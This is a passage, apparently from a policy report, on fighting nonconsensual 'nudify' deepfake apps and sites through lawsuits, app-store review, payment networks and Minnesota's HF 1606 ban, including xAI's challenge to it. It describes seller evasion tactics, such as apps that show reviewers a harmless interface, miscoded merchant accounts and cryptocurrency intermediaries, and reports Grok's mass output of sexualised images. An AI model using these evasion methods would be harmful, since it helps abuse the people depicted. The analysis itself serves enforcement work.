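The bigger practical problem is that operators can quickly bring a site back on a new host or domain. ISD found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, and some groups seemed to keep spare domains in case they lost one. San Francisco's proposed order would cover any site a defendant owns, so the city would not need a new lawsuit for each address. The city would still have to prove who owned the new site, and 80 percent of the domains in ISD's survey had private registration records.

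Moving to a new domain hurts the seller. More than half the visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went directly to the address. A new domain starts without those visitors' bookmarks or the old site's search ranking, and the seller has to win back customers who may not know whether it is the same business. Repeated closures could reduce use even if they never put a seller out of business.

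Traffic data don't yet clearly show that the lawsuits have shrunk the market. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The institute's 2026 survey found roughly twice that monthly traffic, but across nearly six times as many sites, so the two figures can't show whether the market grew or shrank. The market did remain large after San Francisco had sued many of its best-known sellers.

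Lawsuits against foreign sellers can still be useful, even though they are unlikely to recover much money. A default judgment helps if the plaintiff can serve the defendant, identify its sites and persuade suppliers to act on the order more than once. A government lawyer with investigators and subpoena power is better able to do this than a teenager with a volunteer legal team. Neither can bring such a case when someone makes fake nudes at home with a free image model, because there is no seller to sue or advertisement to quote.

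## Nudify apps in the Apple and Google app stores

American officials can reach Apple and Google much more easily than most companies that make nudify apps. A developer may list an address in Henan or Yerevan and ignore its email, but its app gets onto phones through a store run from California. Both companies review apps before listing them and keep up to 30 percent of what customers pay inside an app.

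Both stores already ban nudify apps. Google Play prohibits apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the developer labels them as pranks. This rule applies to the capabilities an app advertises, so it covers a joke X-ray app that undresses nobody but not a working nudify app whose listing mentions only face swaps. To remove the working app, Google has to use its rules against sexual content and nonconsensual deepfakes. Until October 2026, Apple relied on a general ban on content that is offensive or "just plain creepy", including overtly sexual material.

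### Three investigations in 2026

The Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, tested three times how well the stores enforce these rules. It published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January 2026, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* in October.

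The researchers searched the stores as a customer would and downloaded the top results. To avoid undressing a real person, they gave each app an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked it to remove her clothes or put her face on a naked body. Their category was broad enough to include apps that would only put the woman in a bikini or lingerie.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
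| Searches | "Nudify", "undress" and similar terms, plus a list of apps from CNBC | Seven terms, top 10 results for each | 14 terms, top 15 results for each, on accounts for a 13-year-old |
| Apps that met the group's definition | 47 on Apple, 55 on Google | 18 of 46 on Apple, 20 of 49 on Google | 135 across both stores |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue of the apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
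| Removals after the group reported them | 27 by Apple, 31 by Google | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google | 25 by Apple, 6 by Google |

The January figures cover 64 different apps. The total is sometimes given as "more than 100," which counts twice the 38 apps that were in both stores.

Many developers may have been careless rather than malicious. The Polish company behind AI Dress Up, which promised "dressing room fun", told the Tech Transparency Project that the app "should not behave in this way" and released a fix for Android. Swapify's developer said its apps were not "designed, marketed, or intended" for undressing people. These companies resemble the makers of the imaginary clothes-changing app Hemline before Hemline's makers bought the ads about classmates.

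Other apps came with ready-made sexual effects. WonderSnap had a template called "tear clothes", and Bodiva undressed the test figure when the researchers tapped "Show Off Body". A template is better evidence of the seller's purpose than a nude picture that a researcher got by typing a prompt, because the developer chose the effect and added a button for it.

In April, the researchers also looked at how the stores led customers to these apps. An ad for a nudify app was the first result in three of the Apple searches. Google showed a scrolling row of sponsored apps, including one with a template labelled "AI remove clothes". When a researcher typed "AI NS" into Apple's search box, Apple suggested "image to video ai nsfw". Apple's suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two.

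Search keywords chosen by a seller can be evidence of intent, as Grokster's use of "Napster" was. Collart, an image app that appeared in the sponsored results, promised to review its "advertising keywords and search associations". But a store can also match an app to a search without the developer's help, so an app's appearance under "undress" doesn't prove that its developer wanted those customers. Apple and Google could settle this by checking their records of which keywords advertisers bought. Developers aren't responsible for the autocomplete suggestions.

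Publicity had some effect. By the April investigation, Collart, DreamFace and RemakeFace no longer produced nudity, as they had in January, although they would still put a woman in a bikini. By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake".

Searches from the teenage accounts still turned up apps, using terms such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor". According to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026), the Apple account with parental controls reached 24 apps and the one without them reached 61. The Google account with controls reached 51, and the one without reached 47. The researchers did not bypass the controls, but approved the downloads from linked parent accounts. Parents had little reason to refuse, because the stores based their age ratings on what developers told them. Removing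 apps from the stores also did not stop existing customers from using them, since the removed apps kept working on the test phones.

### How the revenue figure reached $3.9 billion

The October revenue figure is 32 times the April one, and the download figure is more than 11 times as high. The market can't have grown that much in six months. In October the researchers searched for more general terms and looked further down the results, which would have brought in ordinary photo and video editors with very large audiences. The 135 apps averaged about 41 million downloads each. Bodiva, which looks much more like a purpose-built nudify app, had just over 10,000 in January.

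The revenue data come from the analytics firm AppMagic. Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026) points out that the totals cover all of the apps' revenue, not just revenue from their sexual features. A subscription to a video editor counts in full even if the subscriber only wants to make birthday clips. An Apple spokesman objected that some of the apps were conventional editing tools, and the company does not accept that an app is a nudify app because it can put someone in a bikini. According to EconoTimes, the Tech Transparency Project did not specify how many of the 135 apps could produce full nudity.

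The $3.9 billion figure also appears to include revenue from Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) names Grok as an example of the apps that earned the money. The researchers had left Grok out of their April count because it refused to undress the women in their test pictures. If they included it in October, the total contains money from people who paid for Grok to answer questions or write code.

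Sherman, a campaign director at the women's rights group UltraViolet, also mistakenly describes the apps' $3.9 billion in revenue as Apple's and Google's. At the maximum commission of 30 percent, the stores would receive about $1.2 billion, and only an unknown part of that would come from undressing people. The January and April totals, $117 million and $122 million, are a better guide to the size of the problem, although they also include revenue from the apps' other uses.

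### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

In mid-July 2026, David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney who had sued the operators of nudify websites, sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google. The letters named 13 apps, eight on the App Store and five on Google Play. The 9to5Mac headline *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* overstates the letters' force, because only a court could have ordered Apple to remove the apps.

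Chiu claimed that the companies were aiding and abetting the apps' developers by hosting the apps, processing payments for them and taking a cut. According to TechSpot, he gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply, and they faced penalties of at least $25,000 per violation if the city sued. He also wanted them to stop processing payments for the developers and to carry out regular reviews to keep replacement apps from appearing.

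ABA Journal's *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues* reports that the letters cite California laws against supporting deepfake services. The most important is probably Assembly Bill 621, which California enacted in 2025 to strengthen its civil law on fake sexual images. AB 621 lets public prosecutors sue, and it extends liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets a violation. If a company provides services that keep a deepfake pornography service running, receives evidence that it is doing so, and does not stop within 30 days, a court will presume that it is breaking the law.

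A warning letter carries much more weight under this rule than it would in a copyright case after *Cox*, because failing to act after notice is enough to create a presumption against the company.

The stores could still argue that a face-swapping app with many ordinary users is not a deepfake pornography service. The 13 apps generally presented themselves as face-swapping tools, but WIRED found that some of their websites showed sexual styles. Those websites would help the city answer the argument, because they show how the developers described the same product where Apple and Google were not reviewing it.

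The stores could also invoke Section 230, because a claim that they should not have listed an app comes close to treating them as the publisher of someone else's material. That defence is weaker against a claim about payments, and Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) describes the letters as about "payment systems, not content moderation". A federal trial court in California made a similar distinction in 2022 in lawsuits over casino-style games, holding that Section 230 protected app stores' decisions to offer the games but not their processing of payments for virtual chips.

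The commission is the weakest part of the city's case. Apple and Google earn commissions from many kinds of apps, so the money shows that they benefited from misuse but is weak evidence that they wanted it. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court was similarly cautious about treating advertising revenue as evidence of intent.

Google said it had removed all five of the apps on its store, suspended hundreds of others with nudification features, and restricted related searches. Apple said it had removed three of the eight on its store and was closing their developers' accounts.

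The deadline passed in mid-August, and the city does not appear to have sued either company since. iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it* reports that about a month after the letters, Apple removed another nudify app, whose ads on Meta had used a deepfake of an American politician. A weakness of any rule based on notice is that a letter about 13 apps gives a store knowledge of only those 13, and a developer can return with another app under a new name.

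Chiu's next letter, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), went to Meta. It cites 332 ads that the Tech Transparency Project had found on Facebook and Instagram. Of these, 298 led to AI image or video apps, and 182 led to apps that the researchers had confirmed could undress people or put them in sexual videos. Chiu again asked for a response within 28 days. In December, Sherman was still urging state attorneys general to hold the app stores accountable.

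### How an app can show reviewers something else

On 2 November 2026, WIRED published an investigation of a network of apps that posed as everyday tools such as language tutors and workout coaches. Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics did the research. One app, Viefur, sold pet portraits but also contained a hidden generator of sexual deepfakes. Users paid for the portraits with coins, which sold at about $4 for 130.

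The trick depends on building the app around a web page that the developer controls. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) describes how a newly installed app contacts the developer's server and sends the customer's language, an identifying code and how the customer found the app. The server then selects which version the app displays. Customers who found the app by browsing the store see pets or hairstyles, while those who clicked on one of the developer's ads on Facebook or Instagram may see dozens of pornographic templates and a button for uploading a photograph.

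A reviewer at Apple or Google would normally be treated as the first kind of customer. Apple told WIRED that the apps had complied with its rules during review and that the developers changed the web content afterwards. Apple removed 19 of the apps after journalists supplied the web addresses involved. Google had removed most of the related apps before WIRED contacted it.

Researchers traced 444 app records through the settings of related websites, according to 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report. On 11 September, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 were on the App Store, so reports of "400 apps" in the stores exaggerate how many were available at once. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the apps were traced to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited.

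The network's advertising was much larger than its presence in the stores. The researchers used features such as the ads' wording to identify more than 84,000 Meta ads since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern. Meta says it banned the operator in 2025. It also told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 ad accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

Apple had changed its guidelines on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings. The new wording explicitly prohibits apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightens the rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". Sherman considers this close to empty talk because Apple's rules already banned such apps. That is mostly right, but the rule on hidden features is still useful because Apple can remove an app for concealing a feature without deciding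 whether undressing people is the app's main purpose.

Concealment should also matter in court, because an innocent developer has little reason to show one product to people who browse the store and another to people who click on a sexual ad. If someone discovers a nudify app's disguise, it is stronger evidence of intent than StreamCast's resistance to monitoring was in *Grokster*.

### What disguise does to a rule based on listings

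A review of app listings can fail quickly. Suppose a store has 1,000 image apps, and developers built 20 of them to undress people while the rest are ordinary. The store rejects any app whose listing advertises undressing.

At first, 18 of the 20 nudify apps advertise nudification, as does one prank app that only pretends to see through clothes. The store flags all 19 apps that advertise it, which catches 90 percent of the nudify apps. Then the developers learn the rule, and 16 of them rewrite their listings to offer face swaps.

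| Listings | Nudify apps flagged | Ordinary apps flagged | Share of nudify apps found | Share of flagged apps that are ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disguise | 18 of 20 | 1 of 980 | 90% | 5% |
| After the disguise | 2 of 20 | 1 of 980 | 10% | 33% |

The store now finds one nudify app in ten, and a third of the apps it flags are not nudify apps. That share rose only because the store no longer flags most of the nudify apps it used to catch. It flags ordinary apps no more often than before. The store's own statistics would also be misleading, since a fall from 19 flagged apps to three could look like success.

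The real stores don't rely on listings alone, and nobody knows what share of nudify apps disguise themselves. In the example, developers can change their listings without losing customers. In practice, they have to tell customers about the sexual feature somewhere, which gives reviewers another place to look.

### Testing the app or tracing its ads

The simplest alternative is to test what an app does. Indicator describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown who tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores by hand. They found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, and another 16 refused only some of their attempts. One app's listing began "Want to make your friends laugh?", and a review based on such listings would have found very little.

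Testing, however, also catches apps that can undress people even though their developers never intended it. A developer in Tokyo told the Tech Transparency Project that he had "no idea" the image model inside his app would produce such pictures, and said he had tightened its settings. Suppose that in the invented store, testing finds all 20 nudify apps but also 200 ordinary apps with poor filters. About 91 percent of the 220 flagged apps would then not have been built to undress people.

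Those 200 results are mistakes if the store wants to punish developers for their purpose, but correct if it requires every image app to have a working filter, which most of the developers can add. A store could reasonably give an ordinary developer time to fix the problem and immediately remove an app that has undressing templates or a hidden interface. Apple did something similar after the January report, when it removed some apps and warned the developers of others.

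A single test before approval would not expose an app like Viefur. Reviewers would need to test apps again after approval, install some of them by clicking on the developer's ads, and pay for subscriptions when developers put the sexual features behind a paywall. This is more work than reading a listing, but a small research group did it for dozens of apps at a time.

App store reviewers could decide which apps to test first by tracing ads to the apps they promote. Indicator found hundreds of Meta ads for an app called Swap Faces in Videos, which had more than 100,000 downloads on Google Play and was rated "E" for everyone. One recurring ad put the actress Sydney Sweeney's face on a woman in a sexual scene. The app's listing was suitable for children, but a reviewer could have learned from the ad what the app was for. Google deleted the app when Indicator reported it.

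Suppose that 12 of the 16 disguised apps in the invented store buy explicit ads on social media. A reviewer who followed those ads back to the store would find 14 of the 20 nudify apps instead of two, and only one of the 15 flagged apps would be ordinary. Capability advertising would be useful evidence again, as long as reviewers looked beyond the store's own pages.

No single company normally checks both the ad and the app. Meta approves the ad and Apple or Google approves the app, so each can miss what is obvious from the two together. Meta already shares the web addresses of nudify sellers with other technology companies, and the stores could check those addresses against the pages that apps load. Apple removed the 19 apps after receiving a list of addresses, which suggests that such a check would work.

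Meta has not always used such information well itself. Indicator audited at least 11,000 ads for nudify tools in 2026 and found that at least 5,909 promoted web domains or publishers it had already reported to Meta. Meta's business partners placed some of the ads. Riverfront Times' *Meta Ran Ads for AI Nudification Apps* reports that about 7,600 ran between April and June 2026 through GatherOne, a Beijing agency that is one of Meta's 11 official agents in China. One of the advertised apps, BAfter, disappeared from Google Play on 21 July, and GatherOne said it had permanently cut off the advertiser.

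Tracing paid ads would miss developers who find customers through affiliates or word of mouth. Better app review would also do little about nudify tools outside the stores. More than half of 557 American teenagers in a George Mason University survey said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves or someone else, according to a Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said many teenagers already knew how to reach these services through messaging apps or directly on the web.

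## Card networks and payment processors

A nudify site on the open web doesn't need an app store, but it still needs a way to take payment. Most people in Western countries pay online by card, and a handful of networks handle nearly all of those payments. Banks and networks can therefore cut a seller off from most of its customers without going to court.

### How a card payment works

Suppose a customer buys $10 of credits on the website of Hemline, the imaginary clothes-changing app. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that a card payment involves at least five parties, namely the customer, the bank that issued the customer's card, the card network, the merchant's bank (called the acquiring bank) and the merchant. Hemline sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, which uses a network such as Visa's to ask the customer's bank for approval. If the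 customer's bank agrees, it sets the money aside, and the transfer usually follows within about a day.

Banks often hire a payment processor to do the technical work. Some processors also sign up small merchants themselves and let them share one arrangement with an acquiring bank. Each of these firms can cut off a seller.

| Firm | Part in the payment | How it can cut off a seller |
|---|---|---|
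| Customer's bank | Approves or declines each payment | Decline payments to certain types of merchant or certain acquiring banks |
| Card network | Connects the banks and sets their rules | Fine the acquiring bank, or stop it from opening merchant accounts |
| Acquiring bank | Collects the money for the seller | Close the seller's account |
| Payment processor | Runs the checkout or signs up the seller | Stop serving the seller |

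The acquiring bank has the most to lose. If customers dispute their payments after a seller has disappeared, the bank has to cover the refunds. The network can also fine the bank for serving a merchant that breaks the rules. The bank therefore assesses each merchant's risk before opening an account. In 2012 a high-risk business, such as an online pharmacy or a pornography site, might pay 10 percent or more of its revenue in fees, while an ordinary shop could pay under 2 percent. Banks also commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months.

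Advertising matters at this stage because the bank needs to know what the merchant sells, and the merchant's website is an obvious place to look. The merchant's line of business also determines the category code attached to every later payment. The bank learns much less from the payments themselves, because a $10 charge for credits looks the same whether the customer wanted a longer skirt or a nude. If Hemline's bank never looks at the website or the ads again, it is unlikely to notice when the company starts promising pictures of undressed classmates.

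### Two studies of spam and its banks

The idea of stopping harmful online businesses through their banks owes a lot to research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam. They identified the sites that sold drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and the larger sales operations that ran them. They then bought products from those operations and traced where the money went, with help from the bank that had issued their cards.

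The 76 purchases the researchers could trace went through only 13 acquiring banks, and three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Those banks were hard to replace. A spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar, but the researchers found no provider willing to set up even a shared merchant account in less than five days. They suggested that American banks refuse certain types of card payment to the acquiring banks that served spammers.

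Levchenko and colleagues had found a bottleneck but had not tested what would happen if someone used it. McCoy and colleagues could test this in their 2012 study because owners of drug and software brands had begun making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to fix the problem or face fines. McCoy and colleagues placed 429 successful orders with 40 sales operations over about two years and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

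The sellers themselves were harder to get rid of. The researchers recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from a seller whose account had gone out of use:

| Accounts that went out of use | Seller used the same bank | Seller used a new bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Drugs, complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
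| Software, complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

After a complaint, most sellers moved to a new bank. Drug sellers were no more likely to stop taking payments than those whose accounts had closed for other reasons. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, but that figure is based on only 16 accounts. Moving was still expensive. A seller could lose sales during the switch, and it could also lose the money its old bank had held back, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

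The software campaign probably worked better because one large manufacturer pursued all the sellers and then complained about each new account they opened. Banks that specialised in risky merchants had little reason to accept a client whose account would soon draw a complaint. One seller told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for another way to take payments. A member of a Russian-language forum reported that all the pirated-software programmes had closed.

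A campaign like this needs someone with the money and patience to keep buying and complaining. Only a brand's owner could complain that a site was infringing it, so two software sellers kept their accounts by dropping the products of the manufacturer that had complained. With nudify tools, no one is obviously placed to fill that manufacturer's role. The women in the pictures rarely know which site to complain about, and most would have no reason to make test purchases every month. A state attorney general's office could make those purchases for a few tens of dollars per site.

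### The attorneys general's letter

In August 2025, the attorneys general of 44 states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple and Google (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked each company to describe how it identified sellers of deepfake intimate images, or of tools for making them, and stopped those sellers from taking payments. They also asked each company to commit to doing more. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, a parallel letter asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to restrict such material in their search engines, which bring nudify sites far more visitors than display ads do.

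The State Attorneys General mainly argued that payment companies already have rules against harmful content and have dropped other sellers for breaking them. They cited Mastercard's 2020 decision to stop processing payments for Pornhub over unlawful videos. That decision shows that a network can act when it chooses to, but Pornhub was a single famous website that Mastercard did not have to search for. Nudify sellers use many names and domains, so much of the work of enforcing the rules against them is finding them.

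The letter cited no legal duty to cut sellers off. Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* describes it as a push for stricter use of powers the networks already have under their own rules, and notes that the Take It Down Act places no specific duties on payment networks. California's AB 621, enacted later that year, gives the state's prosecutors a firmer basis for a similar letter.

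The attorneys general also had a reason to word their letter politely. Visa and Mastercard had dropped a classified-advertising site that carried adult ads after an Illinois sheriff wrote to them. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court considered the sheriff's pressure on the card companies a threat to free speech and ordered him to stop. The attorneys general opened their 2025 letter by stating their "utmost respect for the First Amendment" and phrased their demands as requests.

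Mastercard told Payments Dive that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity on our network" and investigated when it saw or was "made aware of specific instances". Its statement did not address the central request, that the companies search for these sellers without waiting for a report. The other five companies did not immediately respond. As of late 2026, none of the six appeared to have announced a policy change in response.

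### Civitai and its card processor

The clearest recent example of payment pressure on an AI company involves Civitai and began before the letter. Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and buy credits, called Buzz, to generate pictures. Users can also post bounties, which *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes as a market connecting people who want particular AI content with people who will make it for a reward. 404 Media had repeatedly reported that people were using the site to make sexual images of others without their consent.

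Civitai (2025) says that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. It tried to satisfy them without removing all of that content. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned several types of fetish content, stopped users from making money from content showing real people, and made content showing real people harder to find.

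Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) announced that the company's card processor was leaving, and an update added that the processor had left a day early without warning. In May 2025, Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai attributed the ban partly to payment companies and partly to new laws in the United States and Europe.

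Losing card payments hurt Civitai's business. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, even though the company had tried gift cards and cryptocurrency. These figures come from Civitai and cover buyers, not images, so they do not measure how much abuse the change prevented. In October Civitai turned a filtered version of its site into a separate platform without sexual content, which takes cards through Stripe. The original site still allows sexual content but does not take cards.

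Users had downloaded more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a larger platform for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Someone with the right software could still use them. But Civitai had offered the models, a way to run them and an audience in one place. Its closest substitutes were under pressure too. Tensor.Art, a competitor, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

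Capability advertising seems to have played little part in payment processors' decision to drop Civitai. Civitai says they objected to sexual content on an AI platform whether or not it showed a real person. Processors could much more easily recognise a nudify site whose website promises to undress anyone. Such a site would also be harder to reform, because it has no large lawful business to rely on instead.

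### What nudify sites earn and how they take payment

In July 2025, Indicator reviewed 85 nudify sites and produced what it believed was the first estimate of their combined revenue. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* gives that estimate as about $36 million a year, excluding services on Telegram. The estimate appears to be based on web traffic rather than the sellers' financial accounts, so it is approximate.

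Most nudifier sites sell monthly subscriptions or coins that customers exchange for images, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*. Coins make it harder for a bank to tell what customers are buying, because the bank sees only the coin purchase, which can cover many images.

Thred reports that mainstream companies supplied most of the payment systems in 2025, and that some sellers avoided detection by using an intermediary. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* names one intermediary, Luxury Fintech. The State Attorneys General noted card and wallet logos on sellers' webpages, which suggests that these sellers want customers who pay that way.

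Small sellers may never have had their own card accounts. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) examined services that knock websites offline for a fee. One of them took 99.4 percent of its revenue through PayPal. A dedicated card account would have cost $25,000 to $50,000 upfront, more than these businesses could afford. Small nudify sellers with similar budgets would also depend on a wallet or an intermediary. One intermediary probably serves many sites, so cutting it off could interrupt them all at once, at least for a while.

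### Disguised accounts and cryptocurrency

One objection is that sellers will find another way to get paid. McCoy and colleagues saw this happen after Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk in 2011. When the study began, close to 90 percent of the drug payments carried the correct category code. By its last two months, about 70 percent carried a wrong one, such as the code for cosmetics or grocery stores. A seller of pirated software took payments through the account of a car-rental agency in Spain.

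However, disguised accounts are less reliable than honest ones. Using the wrong code breaks the network's rules, so a bank can close the account without deciding whether the product is legal. The person reporting the violation doesn't need to own a brand or be a victim. A nudify site with an account for "photo editing software" could lose it in the same way if its home page advertised undressing people.

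Sellers can also try to screen out test buyers. Some drug sellers started asking new customers for photo ID, and one affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders were then going through. Customers of a nudify site would presumably be even more reluctant to send photo ID.

Cryptocurrency is a more serious problem because a seller can accept it without a bank's permission. In 2012 the sellers of pirated software tried Bitcoin, and by all accounts it did not save their businesses, but cryptocurrency is much easier to buy now. If an intermediary takes a customer's card and pays the seller in cryptocurrency, the card network may see only a purchase from the intermediary, which could have many lawful customers. A complainant then has to show that the intermediary is knowingly serving nudify sites, or at least persuade it to drop them.

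Even so, extra steps put people off. Civitai lost more than half its buyers despite offering other ways to pay, and its users were probably more comfortable with technology than a teenager who wants one fake nude for a dollar. Payment pressure is likely to deter casual customers like that teenager most. It will deter determined customers less, and a site that costs little to run can survive on them.

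### Lawful adult material and the "debanking" order

Another objection is that payment companies end up deciding which lawful material people can sell. In July 2025 Itch.io, an online shop for independent games, hid its adult games from search under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* contrasts this with Civitai, where people had used some of the models to harm others. But Civitai's processors had asked it to remove sexual content that harmed nobody.

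Payment companies have also applied their rules inconsistently. Stripe prohibits adult services, and nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in a trade association's report said it had banned them. Yet it processed payments for AI sites that people used to make nonconsensual pornography, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. Its general policy against sexual content therefore excluded consenting performers but not sellers who did not ask about consent.

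A narrower rule could rely on what the seller advertises. A processor that refused any merchant offering to make nude images of people without their consent would have no reason to refuse adult games or performers who sell pictures of themselves. The rule would be about consent, so the processor could leave questions of taste to its customers. It would also need to make test purchases, because some sellers would rewrite their websites, as developers did with their app-store listings.

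A rule of this kind would also fit better with federal policy. On 7 August 2025, two weeks before the attorneys general wrote their letter, President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking". It told regulators to act against financial firms that refuse customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or that refuse lawful businesses for political reasons. Payment Expert describes the letter as part of a longer dispute over such refusals, including Operation Choke Point, an earlier federal programme that critics accused of pressuring banks to drop lawful businesses.

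The order makes it riskier to refuse a seller whose business is mostly lawful, although a processor could still argue that it refused for commercial reasons, such as the risk of fines and refunds. The order gives much less help to a seller whose business is unlawful. A bank may not be sure which kind of seller it is dealing with, but if it can point to an advertisement offering nudes of "ex-girlfriends", it can explain why it closed the account without reference to politics.

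## Minnesota's nudification ban and the xAI lawsuit

A seller that never mentions undressing people removes much of the evidence that prosecutors, app stores and banks look for. In 2026 Minnesota tried to deal with this by banning the function itself. Under its law, HF 1606, a company is liable when a user makes a realistic fake nude with its product, however the company advertised the product. The ban therefore covers general-purpose AI products as well as nudify sites, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it.

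### What the law prohibits

The Minnesota Legislature enacted the ban as *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*. The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video with it, or from doing so for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image or video to show an intimate part not shown in the original image or video of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person.

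The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from an existing state statute. *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the definition as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast", which covers much more than most people would consider nudity.

| Picture | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A realistic AI nude made from a photograph of a clothed classmate | Yes |
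| The same picture, made with her consent or by her | Yes, because the law has no exception for consent |
| A fully clothed man whom an AI tool has put into a Speedo | Yes, according to the state's own lawyers |
| A crude AI cartoon of a naked senator | No, because it is not realistic |
| A realistic AI nude of an invented person | No, because it shows no identifiable person |
| A fake nude that someone made by hand in Photoshop | No, if it took substantial skill |

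The last row reflects the law's only exemption, for services that require the user's "technical skill". The exemption may also protect some of the open image models that nudify sites run on, if installing and controlling one takes enough skill. A site that lets users run such a model by clicking a single button would not qualify.

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, which is 200 times the penalty San Francisco wants for each violation by the nudify sites it sued. *Bill Summary H.F. 1606* (Pampuch, 2026) describes $500,000 as the minimum in an earlier draft. The person in the picture can also sue the company for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The text does not require the company to have known about the picture or been careless.

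The company behind Hemline, the imaginary clothes-changing app, would break this law the first time a subscriber made a realistic nude of a real person, even if it had not yet bought any ads. The two thousand shops that use the app lawfully would make no difference.

HF 1606 forbids anyone, including an affiliate, to advertise or promote a service that performs the banned actions. An ad's legality depends on the service, regardless of the ad's wording. Minnesota has no equivalent of the wiretap law's clause on ordinary devices, which depends on what the ad promotes. Read literally, Minnesota's rule would forbid an ad that shows Grok turning a family photo into a colouring page, if Grok can also nudify people. It would allow an ad that falsely presented an app as able to make nudes.

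### Grok's image tools and the pictures of early 2026

xAI built Grok Imagine, its image generator and editor, for a mass audience. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the company's own description of a tool designed "so that anyone can use it", with results that arrive in seconds. Grok Imagine also had modes called "Spicy" and "Unhinged", names that promised users fewer restrictions.

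In March 2026 the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN told Minnesota legislators what had happened after X let users edit pictures with Grok and post the results in one click. RAINN cited an estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. These made up roughly 65 percent of its output, and an estimated 23,000 of them showed children.

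The estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the full set of about 4.6 million. The group counted people in swimwear and underwear as well as nudes, and did not determine how many images showed real people who had not consented, so the 3 million figure is not a count of fake nudes. Many of the swimwear images might still break Minnesota's law if they were made from photographs of clothed people, because the law includes the words "inner thigh".

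According to the state's brief, five children depicted in the images brought a class action against xAI in California, two Arkansas families sued over images of their daughters, and a British member of Parliament sued over fake images of herself. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims.

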